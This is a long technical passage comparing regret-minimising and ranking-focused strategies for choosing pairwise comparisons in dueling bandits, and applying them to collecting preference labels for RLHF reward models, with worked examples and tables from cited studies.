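The feature difference between A and B is $(1, 0)$, and A beats B 73 per cent of the time. After $N$ comparisons of this pair the Fisher information is

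$$H = N \times 0.73 \times 0.27 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The bottom right entry stays at zero however large $N$ becomes, so the second weight could be anything. Weights of $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ predict the same results for A and B but put the other 18 items in opposite orders. Those 18 items form 153 of the 190 pairs, so a learner that picks the wrong sign has an ordering error of 0.81. With 200 items of the same kind, the error would be 0.98. A ridge penalty would set the second weight to zero and leave the 18 items tied. Breaking the ties at random gives an expected error of 0.40.

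### How far the argument reaches

The proof describes a learner that already knows which two items are best. A real learner has to find them by exploring, which also teaches it something about the second weight. The item with a second feature of 0.85 would be better than A if the second weight were above $3/0.85$, or about 3.5. Over 10,000 rounds, a low-regret learner must rule this out with an error probability of about 1 in 10,000. Under a normal approximation that treats the first weight as known, this requires estimating the second weight with a standard error of about 0.59. Since the true weight is 1, the estimate has the wrong sign only about 5 per cent of the time, so the learner gets the order right in most runs.

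It helps much less if the true second weight is 0.1. An estimate with a standard error of 0.80 can then rule out 3.5, but it has the wrong sign 45 per cent of the time. Spreading the 10,000 comparisons evenly over all pairs would reduce the standard error to about 0.03, and the sign would be wrong in fewer than one in a thousand runs. So the proposition still applies to learners that explore if a feature hardly matters for finding the best item but determines the order of the rest.

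The proof also assumes that the learner must show two different items. Bengs and colleagues let it pick the same item twice, so a learner with no average regret compares A only with itself and learns nothing about any item. In this setting, the conflict arises without any special features.

Weak regret is less strict, because comparing any pair that includes A adds no regret. Once the learner knows that A is best, it can keep comparing A with each of the other 18 items. Those comparisons do depend on the second weight, so the learner could work out the whole order this way, but the objective doesn't reward it for doing so.

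The argument is also weaker if the features change from round to round, as Bengs and colleagues allow, because the example then works only if the two best items agree on the deciding feature in every round. In their simulations, the feature vectors were random points in a ball, so exact agreement would essentially never happen.

One of their regret bounds even assumes that the learner keeps collecting information about every feature. It requires

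$$\sum_{t} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(M_t)}} \le c\sqrt{T},$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(M_t)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of CoLSTIM's matrix $M$ in round $t$ and $c$ is a constant. New comparisons never reduce this eigenvalue, so the condition forces it to reach roughly $T/c^2$ by the last round. The uncertainty of every score gap then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, and low regret and a good order go together. A fixed set of X-rays has no such variety, because its features stay the same from round to round.

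### Two inferior items in 10,000 rounds

The conflict also affects learners that explore but don't use features. Suppose there are 20 items, and the leader beats item C 75 per cent of the time and item D 80 per cent of the time. C's score is then 0.29 higher than D's under the Bradley-Terry model. With $T = 10{,}000$, Komiyama and colleagues' minimum is about 70 comparisons for C and 48 for D.

Assume the learner makes exactly this many comparisons, all against the leader, and orders C and D by their win rates. The true win rates are 0.25 and 0.20, and the standard error of the observed difference is

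$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{70} + \frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{48}} = 0.078.$$

The true difference of 0.05 is only 0.64 standard errors, so the learner puts D above C about 26 per cent of the time.

If the 10,000 comparisons are spread evenly, each of the 190 pairs gets about 53. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the results estimates the gap between C and D partly from their comparisons with the other 17 items, so the precision of the estimate depends on those items' scores. If those scores are evenly spaced from 0.2 to 3.8 below the leader's, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.10. The true gap is then nearly 2.9 standard errors, and the chance of misordering C and D is about 0.2 per cent.

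Part of the difference comes from rounds that provide no information. For this set of scores, the minimum number of comparisons for all 19 inferior items adds up to about 3,050, and in the remaining rounds the learner can compare the leader with itself. If the learner spread only those 3,050 comparisons evenly, it would misorder C and D about 6 per cent of the time. The rest of the increase, from 6 to 26 per cent, comes from how a low-regret learner distributes its comparisons, with about 1,850 of them going to the leader's closest rival.

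Items near the bottom are no easier to order, even when their scores are further apart. For an item that the leader beats 90 per cent of the time, the minimum is about 25 comparisons with the leader, of which the item wins 2.5 on average. For an item that the leader beats 95 per cent of the time, the minimum is about 19, of which it wins about one. With these numbers of comparisons, an exact binomial calculation, with ties broken at random, gives a 27 per cent chance of putting the two items in the wrong order, although the gap between their scores is more than twice the gap between C and D. If the comparisons were spread evenly, that chance would be practically zero.

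The 26 per cent is an estimate for a learner that explores as little as possible. That minimum holds for very long runs, and practical algorithms usually compare inferior items more often. The calculation also treats the numbers of comparisons as fixed, although they depend on the answers, and it assumes that the learner compares C and D only with the leader.

### Polynomial and exponential decay

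Longer runs help the two learners at very different rates.

| Rounds | Comparisons of C and D with the leader | Misordered, low regret | Misordered, even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 70 and 48 | 26% | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 88 and 60 | 24% | practically 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 106 and 72 | 21% | practically 0 |

Write $q$ for the true difference divided by its standard error. The chance of misordering the pair falls roughly as $e^{-q^2/2}$. For the low-regret learner, both numbers of comparisons are proportional to $\ln T$, and inserting them gives $q^2 = 0.045 \ln T$. The chance of an error therefore falls roughly as

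$$e^{-0.023 \ln T} = T^{-0.023}.$$

This decay is polynomial, and here the exponent is so small that reducing the chance to 5 per cent would take about $10^{26}$ rounds. With evenly spread comparisons, $q^2$ is proportional to $T$, so the chance falls exponentially.

Bergström and colleagues' bound on the ordering error also falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, as long as the average information per comparison does not shrink towards zero in any direction. A learner whose number of informative comparisons grows only with $\ln T$ does not meet that condition.

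### The conflict when only the best item matters

Low regret can even make it harder to name the best item at the end. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008) proved this for ordinary bandits in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*. They relate the regret summed over all rounds to simple regret, which is the gap in expected reward between the best option and the one recommended at the end.

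Suppose that on every problem with yes-or-no rewards, an algorithm's expected regret after $T$ rounds is at most a constant times $\varepsilon(T)$. Take any three or more options with different success rates, all below 1. The theorem guarantees that for at least one way of assigning these success rates to the options,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{suboptimality gap}] \ge \frac{\Delta}{2}\, e^{-D\,\varepsilon(T)},$$

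where $\Delta$ is the best option's lead over the next best and $D$ does not depend on $T$. Good regret-minimising algorithms have $\varepsilon(T) = \ln T$, which turns the right-hand side into a constant times $T^{-D}$. Trying all the options equally often and recommending the one with the highest average reward makes the expected gap fall exponentially.

The proof considers runs in which the best option fails every time the learner tries it. The option then looks worthless, and a learner with low regret has to give up on it after a number of attempts proportional to $\ln T$. If the option really succeeds half the time and the learner gives up after $2\ln T$ attempts, the chance that every attempt fails is $0.5^{2 \ln T}$, or about $T^{-1.4}$. The proof also assumes that the worst option fails every time, so the learner cannot tell the two apart. Whatever the learner recommends in these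 runs, it must miss the best option at least half the time in one of the two possible arrangements.

A learner that cannot reliably name the best item cannot reliably recover the exact order either, because an order with the wrong item at the top is wrong. The theorem covers rewards for single options and does not directly apply to comparisons, but the calculation for C and D shows a similar polynomial decay.

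Bubeck and colleagues stress that their result holds for large $T$. With a small or moderate number of rounds, trying every option equally often leaves few attempts for the best candidates. They show in theory and in simulations that an algorithm designed for low regret can then recommend a better option than equal sampling does. The exponential advantage also disappears if the guarantee must hold for arbitrarily small gaps, because no method can guarantee an expected gap that shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$ in that case.

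Methods designed for the final choice need not try every option equally often. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes Successive Rejects, which works in phases and drops one option after each. With $K$ options, its suboptimality gap falls as

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{c\,T}{H \ln K}\right), \qquad H = \sum_i \frac{1}{\Delta_i^2},$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the amount by which inferior option $i$ falls short of the best and $c$ is a constant.

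Bubeck and colleagues use medical trials to explain when each goal is appropriate. In a trial for a severe disease, every participant is a patient who needs a good treatment, so regret during the trial matters. A company choosing a skin cream formula tests the options before it sells anything, so only the quality of the chosen formula matters.

### CoLSTIM on the X-ray task

After 2,000 comparisons of X-rays, CoLSTIM had a higher ordering error than GURO. This did not surprise Bergström and colleagues, who had included CoLSTIM to illustrate the mismatch between minimising regret and learning the order. The methods followed the same trend in another simulation, with 100 items and 10 features. The tests with human answers did not include CoLSTIM.

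CoLSTIM was still exploring widely, so its poor order is not an instance of the extreme case in the proposition. The constant $c$ sets how much CoLSTIM favours uncertain challengers, and Bergström and colleagues used $\sqrt{35 \ln 2000}$, or 16.3. Over all the pairs shown, the root mean square of $w(z)$ at the end of the run is $\sqrt{35/2000} = 0.13$. Their product, the typical allowance for uncertainty, was therefore still about 2.2 score units, or 22 years of predicted age, so an image that looked two decades younger than the leader could still become the challenger.

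A likely cause is that every pair includes an image that CoLSTIM currently rates among the oldest-looking. That image wins 95 per cent of comparisons with someone who looks 30 years younger, so each such answer adds little information. GURO can compare two middle-aged people, whose order is much less predictable. Bergström and colleagues measured only ordering error on this task, so the result does not show how much regret CoLSTIM avoided by choosing pairs this way.

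### Combining the goals

A low-regret learner eventually orders everything if the Bradley-Terry model holds. It never completely stops comparing inferior items, because $\ln T$ grows without limit, so the chance of misordering any pair falls to zero. Without such a model, these comparisons may never determine the order, because C can do better than D against the leader and still lose to D more than half the time.

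Under weak regret, the learner can get much closer to the full order without adding to its regret. In the example with 20 items, once the learner knows the leader, it could compare the leader with each of the other 19 about 526 times. This would reduce the chance of misordering C and D from 26 per cent to 2.6 per cent.

Another approach is to explore first and exploit afterwards. Wang and Ding (2026), in *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit*, use a single method of finding the best item for three different goals. It works as follows:

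1. Choose any item as the champion and divide the others into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.
2. Hold a knockout tournament in each block. In every match, compare two items until one item's win rate is clearly above one half.
3. After each tournament, let the winner of the block play the champion. The winner of that match becomes the new champion.

The learner's next step depends on its goal. If it only needs to name the best item, it stops. To keep weak regret low, it keeps testing challengers against the champion. To keep strong regret low, it compares the champion with itself, and it repeats the search from time to time if it does not know in advance how long the run will last.

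Bigger blocks receive a larger share of the permitted chance of error, which keeps the total cost proportional to the number of items. If the better item in every pair wins with probability at least $\tfrac12 + \Delta$, the expected number of comparisons needed to find the best of $n$ items with error probability at most $\delta$ is at most of order

$$\frac{n}{\Delta^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + \log\frac{1}{\Delta}\right).$$

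The version for weak regret also keeps the total number of rounds without the best item proportional to $n$, for a fixed $\Delta$.

Wang and Ding contrast this with ordinary bandits, where earlier work proved that a learner cannot achieve the lowest regret by exploring first and then committing to one option. Showing two items in each round eases the conflict, because the learner can keep the likely best item in one position and test others in the second.

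The tournament does not produce a full ranking, however. With sixteen items, it compares only 15 of the 120 possible pairs, and an item that loses its first match is not compared again. The proof requires correct results only in matches that involve the best item, so the other items can end up in any order.

A learner that needs the full order can also explore first, but it incurs far more regret. In the example with 20 items, the minimum average regret for a low-regret learner is about 180 on the probability scale, while spreading all 10,000 comparisons evenly gives about 3,100. Spreading only the first 5,000 evenly and then concentrating on the leader would misorder C and D about 2 per cent of the time. Its regret would be at least 1,560, nearly nine times the minimum.

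### When one choice is enough

This extra exploration is wasted if nobody needs the lower part of the order. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, consider an organisation that wants to pick the best few job applicants or product ideas with a limited number of evaluations. Comparing the two worst candidates may show clearly which is better, but it hardly helps to identify the best few. They therefore propose starting with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, which roughly separate good candidates from bad, and gradually moving to comparisons between the contenders.

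Yet a learner can also concentrate too early. A common rule scores each evaluation as if the final selection came immediately afterwards, so an evaluation that cannot change the current selection has no value. Goldberger and Rudi point out that such an evaluation may still help the learner choose better ones later. Their rule gives priority to evaluations that reduce uncertainty about candidates near the cutoff, and switches to the short-sighted rule only near the end.

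*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) compares a method for finding the best item with one for estimating all the scores. It uses the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a decision method in which a person states how many times better one option is than another. Each answer gives more information than just choosing the better option, and the person answers each question only once.

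The ALEC method re-ranks the options after every answer. It then asks for a comparison between the top-ranked option and the highest-ranked option not yet compared with it. Once ALEC has compared the top-ranked option with all the others, it moves on to the option in second place. A-optimal design instead selects the comparison that most reduces the total variance of the estimated scores.

The simulations drew true scores at random from a range whose highest possible score was nine times the lowest. Every method started with the same $n$ comparisons for $n$ options and then chose $n$ more. The table shows how often each method ranked the truly best option first, over 1,000 runs per row. Noise is the standard deviation of the error in the logarithm of each answer.

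| Options | Noise | ALEC | A-optimal | Random pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.15 | 91.4% | 89.4% | 86.8% | 91.4% |
| 7 | 0.30 | 79.5% | 77.1% | 74.9% | 80.8% |
| 7 | 0.50 | 71.2% | 67.7% | 67.2% | 72.5% |
| 11 | 0.15 | 85.3% | 82.7% | 80.2% | 88.9% |
| 11 | 0.30 | 74.3% | 69.0% | 66.3% | 76.6% |
| 11 | 0.50 | 61.1% | 56.3% | 52.3% | 67.7% |
| 15 | 0.15 | 82.1% | 77.5% | 74.2% | 85.5% |
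| 15 | 0.30 | 68.2% | 60.6% | 61.4% | 76.1% |
| 15 | 0.50 | 56.0% | 47.9% | 43.8% | 67.5% |

ALEC found the best option more often than A-optimal design in every row, and the difference was statistically significant in six of the nine after correction for multiple tests. Its advantage grew from 2 or 3 percentage points with 7 options to between 5 and 8 with 15. With 15 options and moderate noise, A-optimal design was no better at finding the best option than choosing pairs at random. But Calvo Pascual and Mazurek report that A-optimal design performed well on measures of the whole ranking.

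With 15 options and 45 of the 105 possible comparisons, ALEC found the best option in 85.9, 75.2 and 65.2 per cent of runs at low, moderate and high noise. Using all 105 gave 85.5, 76.1 and 67.5 per cent. For finding the best option, the other 60 comparisons added almost nothing at low and moderate noise, and about two percentage points at high noise.

Concentrating comparisons on the leader can still recover the rest of the order. In an example with seven drinks, ALEC produced the same full ranking after 9 comparisons as it did after all 21. With so few options, comparing each one with the leader reveals much of the ranking, especially when every answer also includes the size of the difference.

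## Which objective should guide the collection of preference labels for a reward model?

Minimising regret is a poor guide for collecting a reward model's preference labels. In the most direct test so far, from 2026, two low-regret rules for choosing pairs produced worse reward models than choosing pairs at random. The best alternative is less clear, because some other active selection rules have also failed to beat random selection.

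### From comparisons to a reward model

Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model. They remove the last layer, which predicts the next piece of text, and add a layer that outputs a single number. Call this number $r(x, y)$ for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt. If the annotator preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss for that pair is

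$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big).$$

This loss is the negative Bradley-Terry log-likelihood. Training raises the reward of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the opposite preference.

If developers train only the new layer, the fit is the logistic regression on feature differences described earlier. The features are the numbers the network computes just before its output. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters has 4,096 of them, compared with 35 for the X-rays. Developers often train the whole network, though, so the reward is no longer a weighted sum of fixed features.

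As in any Bradley-Terry fit, the loss depends only on differences in reward, so adding any amount $c(x)$ to the reward of every response to prompt $x$ leaves it unchanged. Suppose two answers to a maths question get rewards of 2 and 1, and two poems written for another prompt get 7 and 5. Rewards of 12 and 11 for the maths answers would fit the labels equally well, so the labels determine only the order within each prompt and do not show that the poems are better than the maths answers.

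Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, relies on the same cancellation. The reward implied by the trained model includes a term that depends only on the prompt. Computing this term would require a sum over all possible responses, but it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared.

One way to determine the constants is to have annotators compare responses to different prompts. *Reviving The Classics* reports that including such comparisons made labelling significantly more efficient. But annotators may find it hard to say whether a good poem is better than a good proof.

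If a prompt has 30 responses, they form 435 pairs, and a project may label only one of those pairs. The reward model has to order the responses in the other pairs using what it has learned from other prompts.

### What the selection methods optimise

Some methods treat labelling as a dueling bandit problem and aim to keep regret low, or the win rate high, during learning. Double Thompson sampling draws two sets of rewards at random from those plausible given the labels so far. It then compares the best response under the first set with the best under the second.

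Others consider only the final policy $\pi$, which picks one response $\pi(x)$ for each prompt. If $r^*$ is the true reward, the policy's suboptimality gap is

$$\max_x \Big[\max_y r^*(x,y) - r^*\big(x,\pi(x)\big)\Big],$$

the value it loses on its worst prompt. Mehta and colleagues (2023) were among the first to use this measure for preference labels. Das and colleagues also used it, and their rule selects the pair with the most uncertain reward gap.

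Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*, adapted that rule to choose the prompt but chose the two responses differently. The first response has the highest estimated reward, and the second is a challenger chosen as in CoLSTIM. They argue that comparisons with poor responses help less in finding the best one. In simulations with three artificial reward functions, their method had the lowest average regret on all three, and a smaller suboptimality gap than its competitors in almost all cases.

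Methods based on optimal design aim for precise parameters. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* divides the labelling budget among prompts so as to maximise the determinant of

$$V = \sum_i \pi_i A_i A_i^{\top},$$

where $\pi_i$ is prompt $i$'s share of the budget and the columns of $A_i$ are the feature differences between its responses. The shares do not depend on any answers, so a team can plan all the comparisons in advance.

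Precision also depends on who answers. Liu and colleagues describe methods that choose the annotator along with the pair. In a common model, an annotator with reliability $\beta$ prefers the first response with probability $\sigma(\beta(r_1 - r_2))$. If the two rewards differ by 0.5, an answer from an annotator with $\beta = 2$ gives more than three times as much information about the difference as an answer from one with $\beta = 1$. Many of these methods assume that each annotator is equally reliable on every topic.

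Finally, the Zhao-Jun rule and GURO aim to put every pair in the right order.

To see how much the objective matters, suppose four responses to one prompt have these estimated rewards, with standard errors in brackets: A 3.0 (0.3), B 2.6 (0.3), C 0.5 (0.8) and D −0.5 (0.8). The table uses intervals of one standard error either side of each estimate, and adds two responses' standard errors to get the uncertainty of the gap between them. It includes three rules compared in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026): MaxMinLCB, InfoMax and the paper's own DeltaUCB.

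| Aim | Method | What it selects | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low regret | Double Thompson sampling | The best response in each of two random draws | Usually A and B |
| Low regret | MaxMinLCB | The response with the best worst-case chance of winning, and its strongest plausible rival | A and B |
| Small suboptimality gap | Verma and colleagues' rule | The highest estimate, and the highest estimate plus uncertainty | A and B |
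| Small suboptimality gap | Das and colleagues' rule | The most uncertain reward gap | C and D |
| Precise win probabilities | InfoMax | The widest interval for the chance of winning | C and D |
| Correct order | Zhao-Jun | The interval for the gap that extends furthest past zero | C and D |
| Large difference in quality | DeltaUCB | The largest plausible reward gap | A and D |

Optimal design is missing from the table because its choice depends on the features, which the example does not give.

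Two methods whose stated aim is a small suboptimality gap select different pairs here. Verma and colleagues' rule behaves like a regret-minimising rule, and they show that earlier regret bounds apply to it.

InfoMax is the closest of these rules to GURO. C's chance of beating D could be between 35 and 93 per cent, and A's chance of beating B between 45 and 73 per cent. When the uncertainties are small, the width of such an interval is about $2p(1-p)$ times the uncertainty of the reward gap. This equals GURO's product up to a constant, except that InfoMax adds the standard errors of the two rewards, whereas GURO uses the standard error of their difference.

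### No gap, but the wrong order

Zhao and Jun object to the suboptimality gap with an example of three responses to one prompt, ordered from best to worst. A reward model that scores the first highest has a gap of zero, but it may not rank the other two correctly. If the true rewards are 3, 1 and 0 and the model gives 3, 0 and 1, it misorders one of the three pairs.

The possible error grows with the number of responses. With $K$ responses, a share $(K-2)/K$ of the pairs does not include the best response. That is half the pairs for four responses, three quarters for eight and 93 per cent for 30. A model could order all of these pairs wrongly and still have no gap. With only two responses per prompt, finding the best one is the same as ordering the pair, so such datasets cannot reveal the problem.

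Zhao and Jun also criticise the measure for considering only the worst prompt. A model that loses 2 points of reward on one prompt in 1,000 has the same gap as a model that loses 2 points on every prompt. That is reasonable if a serious failure on any prompt is unacceptable, but it hides the large difference between the models on the other prompts.

### Optimal design judged by the order

*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* measured success by the number of misordered pairs per question. One experiment used 2,000 questions from the Nectar dataset, with five answers each and 100 features. Another used 2,000 questions from Anthropic's preference data, with two answers each and 36 features. The annotators were simulated, with rankings drawn from a Plackett-Luce model (an extension of Bradley-Terry to whole lists) fitted to the rankings in each dataset.

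| Dataset | Rankings used by the design | Rankings the closest competitors needed for the same error |
|---|---|---|
| Nectar | 150 | 500 |
| Anthropic | 300 | 1,000 |

On Nectar, the closest competitor was Das and colleagues' rule, extended to longer lists. On the Anthropic data, random selection and a simpler design did about as well as that rule.

These tests favour any method that relies on the features, because the simulated annotators followed a weighted sum of exactly the features the learner used. With the original labels from Anthropic's data, D-optimal selection performed worse than the Zhao-Jun rule. The paper notes that its designs may not be optimal for ranking.

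It did not test regret-minimising methods. Online ranking algorithms order the answers to whatever question arrives, but the task here was to choose the questions.

*Reviving The Classics* applies Fisher information to the last layer of neural reward models. It reports strong and stable results compared with other selection methods, across several open language models and datasets. But Liu and colleagues caution that such designs rely on local approximations to the reward model, and that nobody has fully studied how good these approximations are for deep networks.

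### Dueling-bandit rules against random pairs

Early evidence favoured double Thompson sampling. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), Dwaracherla and colleagues compared it with passive data collection and with a rule for selecting informative pairs. Double Thompson sampling performed best and needed far fewer queries than passive collection to reach high performance.

Melikidze and colleagues tested the approach on a wider range of responses. Their procedure worked through the prompts of the UltraFeedback dataset in batches:

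1. Thirty open-weight language models from 12 families each answer every prompt.
2. A group of small networks, attached to a fixed language model, predicts each response's reward. The spread of their predictions gives the uncertainty.
3. The selection rule picks two responses to each prompt.
4. A language-model judge scores both for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. The response with the higher average wins.
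5. The small networks learn from all the answers so far, and the next batch begins.

They then trained a separate reward model on each finished dataset, using the Bradley-Terry loss, and tested each model on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark built on new human-written prompts. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), the benchmark has 1,865 test cases, and in most of them the reward model must pick the best of four responses.

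| How the pairs were chosen | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| DeltaUCB | 62.9 |
| Best and worst of all 30, according to the judge | 60.8 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 60.2 |
| InfoMax | 58.7 |
| Best of four random responses, and one of the other three | 57.7 |
| Random | 56.8 |
| MaxMinLCB | 52.0 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 51.4 |
| A large and a small Qwen model, with no judge | 39.0 |

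The starting model scored 29.0. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of less than 2 points as insignificant, so InfoMax was no better than random selection. Both low-regret rules scored about 5 points lower than random selection.

The low-regret rules found high-quality responses, as intended, so they often compared two strong answers. The resulting reward models were worse even at picking the best of four responses. This is probably because the benchmark includes weaker responses to new prompts, and comparisons between strong answers give little information about what makes a response bad.

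This result need not contradict the 2024 result of Dwaracherla and colleagues. They kept the language model fixed, so their reward model had to recognise good responses of the kind it had seen in training. The benchmark tests how well the reward model handles responses from other sources.

DeltaUCB and double reverse Thompson sampling, the two methods that Melikidze and colleagues introduced, are designed to pair a strong response with a weak one. These comparisons can still be informative when the answer is predictable, because responses that differ more in quality may also differ more in their features. Suppose the feature difference $z$ between two responses doubles and the reward gap rises from 1 to 2. The factor $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.197 to 0.105, but $zz^{\top}$ quadruples, so the comparison gives about twice as much Fisher information. For pairs whose features differ in the same direction,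 the information peaks at a gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92 per cent of the time. At a gap of 5 it is lower than at a gap of 1. *Reviving The Classics* similarly recommends pairs with moderate reward differences that also cover a wide range of features.

Always pairing the same large and small Qwen models gave by far the lowest score, despite the difference in quality between them. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity, and suggest that diversity also explains why random pairs work well for reward models.

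The experiment provides less evidence about ordering as an objective. It did not include GURO or the Zhao-Jun rule, and testing whether a model can pick the best of four responses does not show whether it puts the other three in the right order. The judge also scored each response separately, so its errors may differ from those people make when comparing two responses.

### Where random selection holds up

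Active selection saved only about a third of the labels in this experiment. Reward models needed about 40,000 actively chosen comparisons to match models trained on the full dataset of about 60,000.

Larger savings often include the effect of other changes. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system from the same Google DeepMind group, which models reward uncertainty to select informative pairs. The paper reports that with fewer than 20,000 labels, the system matched a conventional one trained on 200,000. It measures the final language model's win rate, using a larger reward model to simulate human choices. But the new system also updates the language model and the reward model after every batch and changes the training signal, so the tenfold saving does not show how much better its pairs were than random ones. A fairer comparison is with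 the paper's other online system, which draws 16 responses to each prompt and compares two of them at random.

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, isolated the effect of pair choice by keeping the labelling budget and training method the same. They trained four language models of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO, on new responses that each model generated during training. The active method chose prompts on which the model's responses were least predictable, then pairs with a large difference in implied reward. Several reward models and three versions of GPT-5 served as judges.

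Active selection did not consistently achieve a higher win rate than random selection, and it did worse for one of the models when GPT-5-mini was the judge. It also took about 20 times as long per round. But it largely prevented the severe damage that random selection sometimes did to the general abilities of the smallest Gemma model.

Oh and colleagues think that a model's own current responses are so informative that almost any pair is useful. This could also explain why looking for large differences helped Melikidze and colleagues but not Oh and colleagues, since thirty models produce a much wider range of quality than one does. However, Oh and colleagues tested only one active method and did not train a separate reward model, so their result does not rule out that active methods could help reward models.

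Random selection should also do well when the feature differences already cover every direction fairly evenly, unlike in Das and colleagues' example of the one exceptional prompt.

A selection rule with a suitable objective can still fail to beat random selection if its uncertainty estimates are poor. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared active and random selection using five methods of estimating uncertainty, and measured how well the reward model predicted preferences during learning. Active selection was clearly better with three of the methods, including a group of separately trained networks. It did not help with dropout, which estimates uncertainty by switching off random parts of one network, or with the paper's own method.

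## Does a better ordering make a reward model more useful?

A better ordering makes a reward model more useful only if it corrects mistakes that affect the task. Best-of-n, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, depends on the top of the order, while filtering out bad responses depends on the bottom. Reinforcement learning depends on the differences between responses that the language model currently writes, and evaluating language models can depend on any part of the order.

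### Two reward models and four responses

Suppose four responses to a prompt, A, B, C and D, have true rewards of 1.0, 0.9, 0.3 and 0. Model X puts the best response first and reverses the rest, so its order is A, D, C, B. Model Y swaps only the top two, so its order is B, A, C, D. The table gives the true reward from using each model in different ways.

| | Correct order | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
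| Pairs in the right order | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Best of all four | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Best of three drawn at random | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Best of two drawn at random | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Average after discarding the lowest | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Average of the highest two | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

When choosing among all four responses, X loses nothing and Y loses 0.1, although X orders far fewer pairs correctly. A developer who tested only this use would prefer X.

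That developer's choice would work badly for data filtering, which *RewardBench 2* lists among the common uses of reward models. In filtering, developers score candidate training examples and drop those with low scores. With X, the developer would drop B, the second-best response, because X ranks it as the worst of the four, and would keep D, which is actually the worst. Y's mistake does no harm here because A and B are both well above the cutoff.

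X's advantage in best-of-n also disappears if A is missing from some of the samples. When two responses are drawn at random, X's pick averages 0.55, the same as picking one of the four at random. Its gains and losses cancel out because the gaps in the three pairs it orders correctly add up to 1.8, as do the gaps in the three it gets wrong.

Suppose X and Y are used to evaluate two language models, one that always writes B and one that always writes D. X would wrongly rate the second model higher, while Y would rate them correctly. Y would make a mistake only when comparing A with B, where the true difference is small.

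### Pairwise accuracy and best-of-n

High pairwise accuracy does not guarantee that best-of-n returns a good response. Sixteen responses form 120 pairs. A reward model that ranks the worst response first and orders the other 15 correctly gets 105 pairs right, an accuracy of 87.5 per cent, but best-of-16 returns the worst response. Best-of-16 returns the best response if the model ranks it first and reverses the other 15, even though the model's accuracy is then only 12.5 per cent.

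*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n.

Real reward models make less contrived mistakes, and their benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-n performance well. *RewardBench 2* tested 113 reward models by having each choose among 16 responses from the same language model. The prompts came from seven existing tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. Across the reward models, the correlation between the benchmark score and the average performance of the chosen responses was 0.87.

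However, this is evidence only about the top of the order. In most of the benchmark's test cases, the model only has to pick the best of four responses, so the order of the other three doesn't affect the score. A model like X could score perfectly on such a test. The correlation therefore shows that models that are good at picking the best response on one set of prompts are also good at it on others.

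One small part of the benchmark has 102 questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model has to score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and also earns credit if the gap between the two groups is wider than the spread among the correct answers. Scores on this part were less closely related to best-of-16 performance. The benchmark's creators note that none of the seven tests directly requires this skill.

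### Accurate on the data, wrong about the best response

A reward model can fit its comparisons almost perfectly and still lead a greedy policy, which always picks the response with the highest fitted reward, to choose a bad response. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves this for rewards that are weighted sums of known features.

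Their example has four responses and true weights of −1, 0.1 and 0.9. The weights are fitted by maximum likelihood, constrained to sum to zero and to have a length of at most 2. Annotators compare responses 2 and 3 once, and all their other comparisons are between responses 1 and 2. If response 2 happens to beat response 3, the fit from 10,000 comparisons is roughly as follows.

| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward |
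|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Responses 1 and 2 differ only in the second feature, so 9,999 comparisons between them measure the second weight accurately. The first weight depends on a single comparison, which response 2 has a 27 per cent chance of winning. If it wins, the fit makes the first weight as large as the constraint allows, and the greedy policy picks response 1 instead of response 4 and loses 1.0. Its average loss is therefore about 0.27, and more comparisons of responses 1 and 2 would not reduce it. The theorem guarantees only that the loss is at least 0.1, for any number of comparisons above one.

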